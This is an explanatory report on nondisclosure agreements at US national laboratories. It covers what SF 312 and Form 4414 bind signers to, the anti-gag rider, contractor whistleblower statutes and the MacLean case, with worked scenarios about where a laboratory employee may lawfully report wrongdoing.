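# Nondisclosure agreements, anti-gag provisions and publication review at US national laboratories, compared with AI company agreements

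## Who works at a national laboratory and what they may not disclose

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, which grew out of the Second World War and now work on subjects ranging from particle physics to nuclear weapons. Their staff handle several kinds of secrets. They sign a nondisclosure agreement with the United States, Standard Form 312 (SF 312), before they see classified information, and the laboratory reviews their writing before they publish it. Federal law limits what such agreements can demand, mainly to prevent them from being used to stop employees from reporting fraud or danger. Private AI companies also bind their staff to secrecy, and agreements at some of them drew public scrutiny in 2024, so this report compares them with the older federal arrangement.

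### Government property, private employer

At 16 of the 17 national laboratories, the staff work for a contractor, a company or university that runs the laboratory, rather than for the government. The government owns the laboratory and pays for the research. Staff at Oak Ridge, for example, work for UT-Battelle, a company formed by the University of Tennessee and the Battelle Memorial Institute. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page calls these 16 laboratories federally funded research and development centers, a class of privately operated institutions that other agencies also use. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, whose staff are civil servants. NLDC (2021), the council of laboratory directors, lists it as both government-owned and government-operated.

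The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), the government wanted control over fissionable material but also needed academic scientists and industrial firms, so it settled on contracts under which outsiders ran government plants. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Part of its appeal today is that the laboratories can recruit more freely than a government department, because, as Gallo (2026) notes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors.

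Contractor staff greatly outnumber federal staff. In 2024 DOE had about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, though the contractor figure includes staff at weapons plants and cleanup sites. DOE lost more than 3,500 federal employees during 2025, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025).

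The Department of Energy (DOE) can replace the contractor that runs a laboratory while the laboratory carries on, so an old agreement may name a company that no longer runs it. DOE's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), a list dated July 7, shows a contract awarded in March 2026 to a new operator for the Thomas Jefferson accelerator laboratory in Virginia. It also shows that the contracts at Lawrence Livermore and Argonne end on September 30, 2026.

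The employer matters because Congress wrote separate whistleblower laws for federal employees and contractors' employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, who can complain of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. Contractors' employees generally cannot use that process and rely on other statutes, chiefly section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, under which they complain to the contracting agency's inspector general. At Berkeley and Ames the contractor is a public university, so state law on public employees may also apply.

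A civil servant and a contractor's physicist sign the same SF 312, which is a contract between the individual and the United States. The physicist has usually also signed a separate agreement with her employer, and different rules govern that agreement.

### What counts as protected, and who decides

*National security information* is information that an official has classified under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526, to protect national defense or foreign relations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out that almost all of the US classification system is based on such orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. A president can therefore rewrite most of the rules alone, but needs Congress to change the nuclear ones.

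Only designated officials can decide to classify something for the first time. Nearly everyone else who marks a document as classified is applying one of their decisions, which is called derivative classification. In fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The underlying data were poor, but derivative decisions would far outnumber original ones even if the error were large.

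*Restricted Data* works differently. The category comes from the Atomic Energy Act, and the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the online text of DOE's regulation, defines it as all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium)
- the use of that material to produce energy

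Information can enter the category without any official acting. If a physicist works out something new that fits the definition, under the regulation it is presumed classified from that moment until the director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them.

Doubt is a reason for secrecy only until the director takes up the question. In making the ruling, the director weighs whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

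Under the regulation, basic science, magnetic confinement fusion, and the physical properties of plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are also presumed to be unclassified. But material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed to be Restricted Data if they are useful mainly for designing and analyzing weapons.

Despite its name, "Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified. It is information, mostly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that DOE and the Defense Department have jointly moved into a different classified category. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can also classify nuclear information that a private party generated without any government contract, but only in writing and with a public notice.

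The same regulation also prohibits classifying nuclear information to conceal a violation of law, to spare an organization embarrassment, or to hold back information that bears solely on public or worker health. An employee can challenge a classification on these grounds, but she may not treat the information as public because she thinks it was classified for one of these reasons.

*Controlled unclassified information* is information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It covers a wide mix of material, including certain personal records and export-controlled technical data. The National Archives keeps the list of categories, and people who handle the documents use it to mark them.

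*Unclassified controlled nuclear information*, a category that matters especially at the laboratories, can include security measures at a nuclear facility. It has its own statutory basis, section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) cites as the source of DOE's rules. A DOE-authorized Reviewing Official decides whether a document contains it. Anyone who produces or holds material that might contain it must consult that official, according to the rule as posted on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The rules provide for civil and criminal penalties, so a person cannot assume that information is safe to share because it is unclassified.

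The last category is *company and partner secrets*. The laboratories handle many of these because the federal acquisition rules give such centers more access to suppliers' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor gets. In exchange, Gallo explains, a center may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The company that owns the information first marks what it considers proprietary, and its agreement with the laboratory determines what the staff may do with it.

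### Agreements, limits on agreements, and review

Three different controls act on all this information, and people often run them together.

A nondisclosure duty can come from an agreement, which binds the person who signs it. The usual one is SF 312. Someone who needs sensitive compartmented information, a category of classified intelligence, also signs Form 4414. The laboratory contractor may have its own confidentiality agreement covering inventions, business information and partners' data.

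A second control applies to whoever writes or imposes those agreements. Congress wrote a paragraph, called the anti-gag statement, saying that a nondisclosure agreement does not alter whistleblower rights. The anti-gag rider, a yearly appropriations provision (section 743 for fiscal 2026), bars spending on agreements that lack this statement. Its companion, the contractor confidentiality ban (section 742), bars funding for entities whose agreements stop staff from reporting fraud, waste or abuse to investigators. Both provisions protect staff's ability to report wrongdoing to people entitled to hear about it, but neither makes secrets public.

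The third control is the review of documents. In publication review, a laboratory checks a paper, talk or dataset before public release. Prepublication review is a separate duty, under which people with intelligence access must submit their writings to the government, including after they leave.

An author whose paper has cleared review may release that text, but the clearance doesn't allow her to answer every question about it at a conference. People can also have a duty to submit documents for review without having signed an agreement, because the nuclear classification regulation requires anyone with access to Restricted Data to submit potentially classified material.

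A complaint does not need the laboratory's approval, because a report to an inspector general is not a publication. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation. Employees must still send classified details by a secure route to someone cleared to receive them.

### One physicist, from hiring to departure

A physicist hired to study how plutonium behaves under compression at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, would receive her offer from Triad National Security, the company that Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M formed to run the laboratory. She may sign Triad's own confidentiality terms on her first day. The contractor confidentiality ban applies to those terms even before she sees any classified information.

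She receives her security clearance some months later. She must sign SF 312 before she can read classified reports. The form should include the anti-gag statement. If her work later draws on intelligence about foreign weapons programs, she also signs Form 4414.

A researcher with a new result might take it to a derivative classifier, a trained person authorized to decide from written guidance whether a document is classified. The classifier is probably a colleague. *Protecting knowledge* (Gibson and Lunn, 2026) describes the derivative classifiers at Los Alamos as laboratory employees, and *Protecting the enterprise* (Del Mauro, 2023) adds that they are subject experts who volunteer for the role. The person applying federal secrecy rules to the researcher's work therefore has the same employer, the contractor that runs the laboratory.

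The colleague works from DOE's guides and cannot declassify anything unless DOE has delegated that power to him. If the guides do not cover her result and it fits the definition of Restricted Data, she must protect it until the Office of Classification decides.

Part of her work is unclassified, so she drafts a journal article on it. The draft goes through publication review, where a reviewer may also ask whether it reveals an industrial partner's data. Meanwhile, a newspaper prints something close to her classified result. A leak does not automatically declassify information, and the regulation forbids her to confirm the story or comment on its accuracy, even to tell a reporter that it is wrong.

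Suppose a Triad employee who has signed SF 312 finds that a subcontractor billed for tests it never ran. She can report this to DOE's inspector general, and neither SF 312 nor Triad's terms can lawfully prevent her. If Triad demotes her for reporting it, she can seek a remedy under the whistleblower statute for contractor employees. An employee of the National Energy Technology Laboratory with the same complaint would use the law for federal employees.

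When she eventually leaves for a university, she is still bound by her SF 312 obligations and, if she signed Form 4414, by the duty to submit relevant writings for prepublication review. Triad might also offer her severance pay in return for a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. That would be a new agreement, and she would need to check it against the limits on agreements before signing.

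### The agencies involved

DOE owns the laboratories, writes the operating contracts, and, through its Office of Classification, decides what is Restricted Data. Its Office of Science oversees ten of the 17 laboratories. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside DOE and that began work in 2000. Even the chief classification officer at Los Alamos, a laboratory employee, holds a credential from DOE and NNSA.

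The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and issues both SF 312 and Form 4414. It also has a small role in nuclear secrecy, because the director and DOE jointly decide how to handle certain information about other countries' nuclear programs.

The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures and retaliation complaints from federal employees. It is unrelated to the special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints for criminal investigations. Most laboratory staff are not federal employees, so it is not the right office for them.

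Inspectors general are watchdogs inside agencies, and laboratory employees are most likely to deal with the one at the Department of Energy (DOE). Its hotline accepts allegations from federal employees, contractors and the public. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) reports 4,465 contacts between October 2025 and March 2026, of which staff took 387 forward for evaluation. In the same six months, the office closed 43 whistleblower matters, 42 by letter and one with an investigative report that substantiated retaliation. The office can close a case by letter for many reasons, so these figures don't measure how many complaints had merit, but they do suggest that a whistleblower should not count on a formal finding in her favor.

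## What Standard Form 312 binds a signer to, and whom a signer may still tell

SF 312 is a contract of twelve numbered paragraphs. The signer gets access to classified information and in exchange accepts duties that normally last for life. Many of those duties would bind her anyway, because statutes already make the worst disclosures a crime. The *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, an older guide for signers from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the executive branch, gives the form's main purpose as informing people of their responsibilities. The second purpose is to give the government a contract that it can enforce in civil court or through administrative action.

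### The promises, paragraph by paragraph

The paragraph numbers here follow the July 2013 version, the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

Paragraph 1 defines classified information as "marked or unmarked" and includes oral communications, so a physicist who hears a classified figure in a meeting must protect it. The definition also covers information that meets the standards for classification while an official decides whether to classify it. It includes information classified under any executive order or statute, and ISOO confirms that this covers Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data.

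In paragraph 2 the signer acknowledges receiving a security briefing, which should have covered how to find out whether another person is approved to receive classified information.

In paragraph 3, which contains the central promise, the signer agrees never to divulge classified information unless she has officially verified that the government authorized the recipient to have it, or the responsible agency has told her in writing beforehand that she may disclose it. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must get an authorized official to confirm that it is unclassified before she releases it. She may still show the material to an authorized person, so she can take a draft to a derivative classifier.

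Under paragraph 4, a signer who breaches the agreement can lose her clearance, any position of trust that depends on it, and her employment or other relationship with the agency that granted it. For laboratory staff, the threat to employment is indirect. ISOO explains that the government cannot fire or discipline someone who is not its employee, but it can revoke her clearance, stop her employer from using her on classified projects, and act against the employer under its contract with the government. A physicist at a weapons laboratory may have little work to do without a clearance.

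The same paragraph warns of criminal liability under several statutes, including sections 793 (defense information), 794 (delivering that information to a foreign government), 798 (codes and communications intelligence) and 1924 (removing classified documents to an unauthorized place) of title 18. Asterisks mark two others, on diplomatic codes and on government employees who pass secrets to foreign agents, as not applying to non-government signers, such as a physicist employed by a contractor. The list omits the Atomic Energy Act's separate offenses for disclosing Restricted Data.

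Under paragraph 5, the signer assigns to the government all royalties and other payments from any disclosure of classified information that breaks the agreement. The signer keeps the royalties from a memoir that contains nothing classified. Under paragraph 6, the government may seek any available remedy, including a court order to prevent a disclosure. It can also sue for money damages, according to ISOO.

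Under paragraph 7, the government owns or controls classified information until an authorized official or a court, in a final ruling, decides otherwise. The signer must return classified materials on demand, when her job ends, or when she no longer needs access. Failing to return them on request may be a crime.

Under paragraph 8, all of these obligations last until an authorized government representative releases the signer in writing, even if she retires or loses her clearance. But the duty of secrecy covers classified information, so once the government declassifies something, the form no longer requires her to keep it secret. She can also request a declassification review of a document.

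Paragraph 9 keeps the rest of the agreement in force if a court strikes out one provision. Paragraphs 10 and 11 concern whistleblowers. In paragraph 12 the signer confirms that she has read the agreement and that the briefing officer made the relevant order, statutes and regulation available to her. She is entitled to read them before she signs.

The form ends with a separate security debriefing acknowledgement for people who are leaving or losing access. Signers reaffirm their duties and promise to report to the FBI any attempt by an unauthorized person to solicit classified information. *Prescribed standard forms*, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that currently governs SF 312, lets agencies record the debriefing another way.

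That rule also lets a laboratory contractor's representative accept the form on behalf of the United States. A new employee may therefore hand her SF 312 to the same office that collected her company confidentiality agreement. When she leaves, the contractor must deliver the SF 312 to the government, which keeps it for 50 years from the date she signed it.

### What the signer must have known

The form has no sentence on how careless or deliberate a person must be before she is liable. An earlier version of the implementing rule did, and it survives in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2009). A signer could be liable only if she knew or reasonably should have known two things:

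- that the information was classified, or met the standards and was awaiting a decision
- that her action would result, or reasonably could result, in an unauthorized disclosure

The rule also excluded liability when nothing beyond "pure speculation" suggested that the information was classified or awaiting a decision.

This standard is closer to negligence than to intent. Suppose a physicist copies a number from an unmarked slide at a classified briefing and later uses it in a public talk. She may sincerely have forgotten where it came from, but the government could argue that she should have known. If she instead publishes a result in a field that no classification guide covers, and an official later decides that it is sensitive, the old rule would protect her, because it expressly excluded unclassified information that someone might classify later.

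That exclusion protects the physicist less in nuclear work, where new information can fall within the definition of Restricted Data before any official has seen it. She would have to rely on the knowledge requirement instead and show that she had no reasonable way of recognizing what she had found.

The current rule no longer includes the liability standard, so no current regulation guarantees it to a signer. She could still cite it as the government's own reading of the contract, because ISOO's booklet gave it to signers as the threshold for breach. The standard never governed criminal cases. Section 798 requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully," while one part of section 793 covers someone who loses defense documents through gross negligence.

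### Declining to sign

An employee does not have to sign on the spot. ISOO advises the agency or contractor to give her a reasonable period to think if she wants one, and to state its length in writing. She cannot negotiate the wording, which the Justice Department approved as enforceable, and an agency may not accept a copy she has altered. An agency needs a waiver from the Director of National Intelligence to use different wording.

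An employee who refuses to sign Standard Form 312 gets no access to classified information. The current rule has an exception for emergencies, but it does not help someone who needs access for her regular work. The agency must deny or withdraw her clearance, and she may then be removed from her job. The employer should tell her about these consequences before she decides. If she refuses, the criminal statutes still apply to any classified information she has already seen.

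Someone without a clearance should not sign SF 312. ISOO considers it inappropriate to collect the form from people who might need a clearance later, so a laboratory that includes the form in every new employee's paperwork is misusing it. A person who signed at a previous job ordinarily does not need to sign again, unless nobody can find the old copy with reasonable effort.

### What the form leaves out, and how Form 4414 differs

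SF 312 covers only classified information and information awaiting a classification decision. It does not cover controlled unclassified information, unclassified controlled nuclear information or a company's trade secrets. For example, it does not forbid a signer to discuss an unclassified budget overrun, although some other duty might.

Standard Form 312 contains no nondisparagement clause. A signer may call the laboratory's management incompetent, oppose the weapons program she works on, or write to a newspaper about either, as long as she reveals nothing classified.

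ISOO states that SF 312 contains no express or implied requirement of prepublication review, though it recommends that authors who worry a text may contain classified information submit it voluntarily. The laboratory's own publication review still applies. A physicist who skips that review may have broken her employer's policy, but she has not violated SF 312 if the paper contains nothing classified.

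Form 4414 is stricter on this point because its signers promise to submit their writings for prepublication review. Under the Justice Department's rule for such agreements, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), for example, an author must submit the material before discussing it with a publisher or an uncleared co-author. The requirement still applies if a spouse or ghostwriter prepares the text. Failing to submit is a breach even if the published work contains nothing classified.

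So a former laboratory employee who publishes a harmless memoir without review could breach Form 4414 while complying with SF 312. Anyone who has held intelligence access can't safely rely on SF 312, the more lenient form, without knowing which forms she signed. ISOO notes that a signer can ordinarily keep a copy of her SF 312 if she asks for one.

### Paragraphs 10 and 11

Under Paragraph 10, the anti-gag statement, the agreement does not alter an employee's existing rights, duties or liabilities relating to classified information, communications with Congress, reports to an inspector general, or "any other whistleblower protection." Paragraph 11 opens similarly and then lists particular laws. Both paragraphs end by making those laws controlling, so a statutory right to report overrides any conflicting promise earlier in the form.

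They also preserve liabilities, since the list in paragraph 11 includes the criminal secrecy statutes alongside the whistleblower ones. Neither paragraph gives anyone a new right to disclose a secret, so a signer who wants to know whether she may report something has to look for that right in a statute.

Laboratory staff have to look harder than civil servants to find their protections, because the whistleblower laws named in paragraph 11 mostly cover other people. The paragraph cites the protections for federal employees and the armed forces, and provisions on inspectors general and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't name section 4712 of title 41, the main law for contractors' employees, or DOE's own statute on classified disclosures. The form covers those only through the last item of paragraph 10, a catch-all for other whistleblower protections. A contractor's employee who reads only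 the list in paragraph 11 could wrongly conclude that she has almost no rights.

Steven Aftergood explained in FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2013) that all of paragraph 10 was new in July 2013, as were parts of paragraph 11, including the references to laws on reporting to inspectors general. The new wording imposed no new obligations on signers. Aftergood thought the more significant change was that the Director of National Intelligence, rather than ISOO, issued the form, which at the time applied to nearly 5 million cleared people.

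People who signed earlier versions have the same protections. *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information*, a Department of Veterans Affairs notice to its staff, tells them to treat the statement as part of any nondisclosure agreement they have signed. The same law covers older copies of SF 312 and Form 4414.

A later revision changes paragraph 10 again, adding the Office of Special Counsel where the 2013 text mentions only reports of wrongdoing "to an Inspector General." This helps civil servants, such as those at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, who might read the 2013 form to mean that only an inspector general could take their reports. They could already go to the Office of Special Counsel, because the federal whistleblower statute protected disclosures to it and the 2013 form preserves that right through its catch-all and paragraph 11. The revision has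 little practical effect for contractors' employees, who generally cannot use that office. The older form is marked "Rev. 7-2013" at the foot of the page.

### Two laws for contractor staff

Two statutes matter most when a contractor's employee decides whom to tell.

Section 4712, the general provision in the U.S. Code, protects her if she reasonably believes that her information is evidence of gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a gross waste of federal funds, an abuse of authority, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She must report to someone on a fixed list, which closely follows the one for Defense Department and NASA contractors: members of Congress and committee representatives, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, federal contract overseers, law enforcement, courts and grand juries,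 and managers at the contractor whose job includes dealing with misconduct. Section 4712 gives her no right to disclose classified information beyond what other law allows.

DOE's own statute fills that gap for many laboratory staff. It protects employees of DOE and its contractors who are "engaged in the defense activities of the Department," and it covers classified disclosures to a short list of recipients. Congress moved the statute, *Whistleblower protection program*, to section 6242 of title 10 of the U.S. Code in December 2025, so older notices and policies cite it as section 2702 of title 50 or as section 3164 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000.

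It is not entirely clear who counts as engaged in defense activities. The Department of Energy's regulation defines the term in terms of nuclear weapons, military nuclear material and the protection of sites that produce them. But *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001), the department's accompanying explanation, treats all departmental work involving classified information as covered. A researcher whose classified work is unrelated to weapons should ask the inspector general to confirm that the statute covers her before she relies on it.

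### Five people a signer might tell

*A cleared supervisor* can hear classified details if he also has a need to know them for his work. The signer has to check both his clearance and his need to know, and she must use a secure room or system. She can raise unclassified concerns with him freely. Her protection against retaliation is less certain. Section 6242 does not list supervisors unless the Secretary of Energy has designated them, and section 4712 covers a report inside the company only if it goes to someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. An immediate boss may not qualify. If he does not, SF 312 still permits her to tell him, but neither statute clearly protects her for doing so.

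The DOE inspector general is the safest recipient for most laboratory staff, because both statutes include that office. Section 6242 also includes the FBI. A signer can make an unclassified report to the inspector general through the public hotline. For a classified report, the signer should use the hotline only to ask for a secure way to make it, without describing the classified information.

Under section 6242, she may take classified evidence to *a congressional committee* only through a member of a committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the agency concerned, or through a member of that committee's staff who has the right clearance. Her local representative qualifies only by sitting on such a committee. Members need neither a clearance nor a signed SF 312, but ISOO points out that they do need a reason to know the information, and agencies often settle access by agreement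 with the committee chairman. She must also get the inspector general's guidance before she goes to the committee, which some whistleblowers will dislike because it means telling the executive branch first. She can send unclassified evidence of the kinds that section 4712 covers to any member of Congress without meeting these requirements.

*An uncleared lawyer* may not receive classified information, however good the reason for consulting him. Attorney-client privilege does not change this, though it can keep a conversation out of court. Once she has removed anything classified, the signer can give him her copy of SF 312, the dates of her complaints, her performance reviews and an account of how managers treated her. If he can't advise her without the classified details, she needs either a lawyer whom the government has cleared for them or written authorization from the agency. Telling him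 the unclassified facts does not breach the form, but he is not on the list in section 4712, so she still has to make her report to someone who is.

A signer may never give a journalist classified information. This holds even if the information has already been published, although ISOO accepts that merely quoting the published source is not in itself a second disclosure. SF 312 does not stop her from giving a journalist unclassified information, but her employer's confidentiality agreement or the rules on controlled information might. Journalists are also not on section 4712's list of people to whom disclosures are protected. If her employer fired her for giving a journalist accurate, unclassified information that embarrassed the laboratory, she could therefore have no remedy under section 4712, even though she had complied with SF 312.

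Contractors' employees who work for an intelligence agency have a different list of people they may tell. Under the law that ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts* reproduces, that list includes the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, the head of the contracting agency and the congressional intelligence committees. This matters at the laboratories because section 4712 does not apply to elements of the intelligence community and excludes certain disclosures by their contractors' staff.

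### When a secrecy rule defeats protection

Federal employees sometimes have protection when they go to the press. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal in Las Vegas. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals on a possible plot to hijack passenger flights. Days later it sent a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. He asked a supervisor, who told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done, so he told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours. The agency learned only later that MacLean was the source,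 and fired him in 2006.

The message was unclassified "sensitive security information," a category that the TSA protected by regulation. The whistleblower statute for federal employees protects a disclosure like MacLean's unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law" or an executive order specifically requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs. The government argued that the first exception applied.

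The Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that "law" in this exception does not include an agency's regulations. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section and only "law" here. If regulations counted as "law", an agency could escape the statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Court also rejected the government's reliance on the statute behind the regulation. That statute did not itself prohibit anything, because it only told the TSA to prohibit disclosures that the agency decided would harm transportation security.

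Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Kennedy, agreed that a regulation alone was not enough. But she read the statute as an order from Congress to keep this kind of information secret, which left the agency only to work out which items it covered. She also noted that the ruling was narrow, since Congress could reverse the result by adding a few words that prohibited the disclosures directly. The majority agreed that Congress could change the rule, and added that the president could too, by executive order.

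Under the decision, a federal employee at DOE who tells a journalist national security information has no whistleblower protection, because an executive order makes that information secret and the second exception applies. Disclosing Restricted Data would very probably be unprotected under the first exception, because the Atomic Energy Act itself makes unauthorized disclosure an offense. An employee does not lose the whistleblower statute's protection by disclosing information that only an agency regulation or internal policy keeps secret.

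Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the Secretary of Energy to issue regulations or orders prohibiting the release of unclassified controlled nuclear information, and leaves the Secretary to judge which releases would do significant harm. That looks much like the TSA's statute, so an employee whom DOE fired for disclosing such information would have a serious argument under *MacLean*. Testing that argument would be risky, because the whistleblower statute deals with retaliation at work, and winning under it would not necessarily spare her the separate civil and criminal penalties.

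These exceptions also apply only to public disclosures. The statute, as ISOO reprints it, has a separate provision for reports to the Special Counsel, an inspector general or another official the agency head has designated, and that provision has no exception for secrets. A federal employee can therefore be protected when reporting classified information to an inspector general but not when giving the same facts to a reporter.

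*MacLean* offers little protection to most laboratory staff, because it interprets a law that covers federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. A physicist on Triad's payroll is neither. Paragraph 11 of her SF 312 cites that law but only preserves existing rights. If a contractor's employee did what MacLean did, section 4712 would protect her call to the inspector general and might protect her question to a supervisor, depending on his role. It would not protect her call to the reporter, even if everything she said was unclassified and she won the argument over the word "law", because its protection depends on who received the information.

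### An engineer and a falsified calculation

Suppose an engineer at Lawrence Livermore runs a classified calculation of how a weapon component behaves in a fire, and the result exceeds a safety limit. Weeks later she sees the report the laboratory sent to NNSA. It cites her run but gives a lower figure, within the limit, and she believes someone changed it on purpose.

She should leave the evidence where it is. Taking a printout home or photographing the screen could breach SF 312 and violate section 1924, whatever her motive. She can write up what she found, but only on a computer approved for classified work.

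She may ask her supervisor about the discrepancy if he has the clearance and works on the project. It may have an innocent explanation, such as a later run with corrected inputs. If the supervisor signed the report, though, she has good reason to go straight to the inspector general.

Her first call should be short. She can say that she works at the laboratory, that she suspects someone falsified a safety document, and that her evidence is classified. She should leave out the component, the figures and the nature of the hazard, because a weakness in a weapon may itself be classified. She can then ask how to deliver the rest securely.

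DOE's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a signer to give the inspector general each marked document she plans to disclose. She must also submit any unmarked ones from a classified subject area, which would include her own notes. The inspector general sends the documents to DOE's classification officials, who decide what is classified. If she would rather explain the problem in person, she must first describe to the inspector general in detail what she intends to disclose, possibly in writing. Both offices must protect her identity, within legal limits.

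Section 6242 requires "direct and specific evidence," so her original output and the altered figure would help her far more than a general suspicion about the team. Unlike section 4712, it does not list danger to health or safety among the kinds of wrongdoing it covers, so she should describe the falsification as a violation of law or regulation, and not only as a hazard. That should not be difficult, because DOE's nuclear safety rules require contractors to give the department complete and accurate information. If the laboratory used the false figure in testimony, she could also allege that it made a false statement to Congress. She needs only a reasonable belief in what she alleges, not proof in advance.

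If the inspector general's office does nothing, she can ask it to identify a committee member or cleared staff member who may receive the evidence, most likely on one of the Armed Services committees, and to advise her on how to deliver it. She still cannot take the calculation to a newspaper, even if she thinks officials are keeping the figure classified to hide the falsification.

If her manager then takes her off the project, she can complain to the director of DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous. The Secretary of Energy can order the contractor to undo the retaliation. If the contractor refuses, section 6242 lets the Secretary sue but does not mention a suit by the employee. Under section 4712, she can go to court herself within two years of exhausting the administrative process, and she cannot waive that right.

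The *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, may give her a third route. It covers retaliation for disclosing dangers to public or worker health and safety. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in dangerous activities, which could help her if her manager tells her to do work that depends on the false figure. Pursuing one remedy can rule out another on the same facts, so she should take the dates and the unclassified correspondence to a lawyer before she files.

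## Testing a federal nondisclosure agreement against the anti-gag law

Paragraph 10 is in SF 312 because Congress requires it, and Congress requires the same words in every other nondisclosure agreement that the government uses. Three provisions impose the requirement:

- *Section 743* of the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, the anti-gag rider, cuts off money for agreements that lack the anti-gag statement.
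- *Section 2302(b)(13)* of title 5 of the US Code forbids federal managers to enforce such agreements against federal employees.
- *Section 115* of the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 limits how far the government can enforce them against anyone.

Someone who has to sign, draft or audit an agreement can test it with five questions:

1. Does the document restrict what a person may disclose? If so, treat it as a nondisclosure agreement, whatever its title.
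2. Who signs it? All three provisions protect most federal employees, but section 2302(b)(13) does not protect a laboratory contractor's staff. A looser rule applies to people outside the government who do intelligence work.
3. When did the person sign? An agreement that met the law of its day usually remains enforceable.
4. Does it contain the full anti-gag statement, and does any other clause contradict that statement?
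5. If it fails, which provision does it break? The answer determines who can complain and how the agency can repair the agreement.

### Documents that count

None of the three provisions defines a nondisclosure "policy, form, or agreement," but the agencies that apply them read the phrase broadly. The Office of Special Counsel advises managers that a supervisor's instruction can count as an informal policy, so an email telling staff to keep something confidential needs the statement too. It gives the example of a supervisor who makes everyone in a program promise not to discuss it, without mentioning their right to report wrongdoing, as a possible violation.

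The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, has also had to decide what counts as a nondisclosure agreement. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) included documents that implied a duty of secrecy, even though nobody had called them nondisclosure agreements. It also included an electronic acknowledgement that staff accept before seeing certain compartmented information. An auditor who searches a laboratory's files only for "NDA" would miss both.

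It is less clear whether the anti-gag law applies when an employee settles a case against her agency and promises not to reveal the terms, as often happens. *Prohibited Personnel Practice 13*, which the Merit Systems Protection Board wrote soon after the 2012 act, said that the board, which hears federal employees' appeals, would probably have to decide this question. A drafter can avoid the problem by including the statement.

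### Section 743, part by part

Congress's *Financial Services and General Government and National Security, Department of State* (2026), a bill print from January, contains the rider's wording. The president signed the final package on February 3, according to the Office of Rep. King-Hinds' *Five More Full-Year Funding Bills Now Law* (2026). The rider is now section 743 of Division E of Public Law 119-75.

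*The spending ban* is in subsection (a). No agency may use appropriated money to "implement or enforce" SF 312, Form 4414 or any other nondisclosure policy, form or agreement that lacks the anti-gag statement. An agency implements an agreement when it has people sign it, so it can violate the ban long before anyone breaks the agreement. The ban covers money from "this or any other Act," which matters at the laboratories because DOE gets its funding from a different appropriations act, the one for energy and water development.

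*The statement* is the one in paragraph 10 of SF 312, and its four subjects are:

- classified information
- communications to Congress
- reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel about lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- any other whistleblower protection

An agreement does not meet the requirement if it lists the four subjects but leaves out the closing sentence, which makes the relevant laws and orders controlling.

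Drafters should take the statement from section 743 itself or from the current section 2302(b)(13), because faulty copies are in circulation. The Department of Energy's web notice, *Whistleblower Protection and Nondisclosure Agreements*, has an older version that mentions reports to an inspector general but not to the Office of Special Counsel. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2013) announced the new paragraph 10 of SF 312. Its copy is worse, because a stray fragment about the law protecting covert agents' identities interrupts the third subject in the statement's list.

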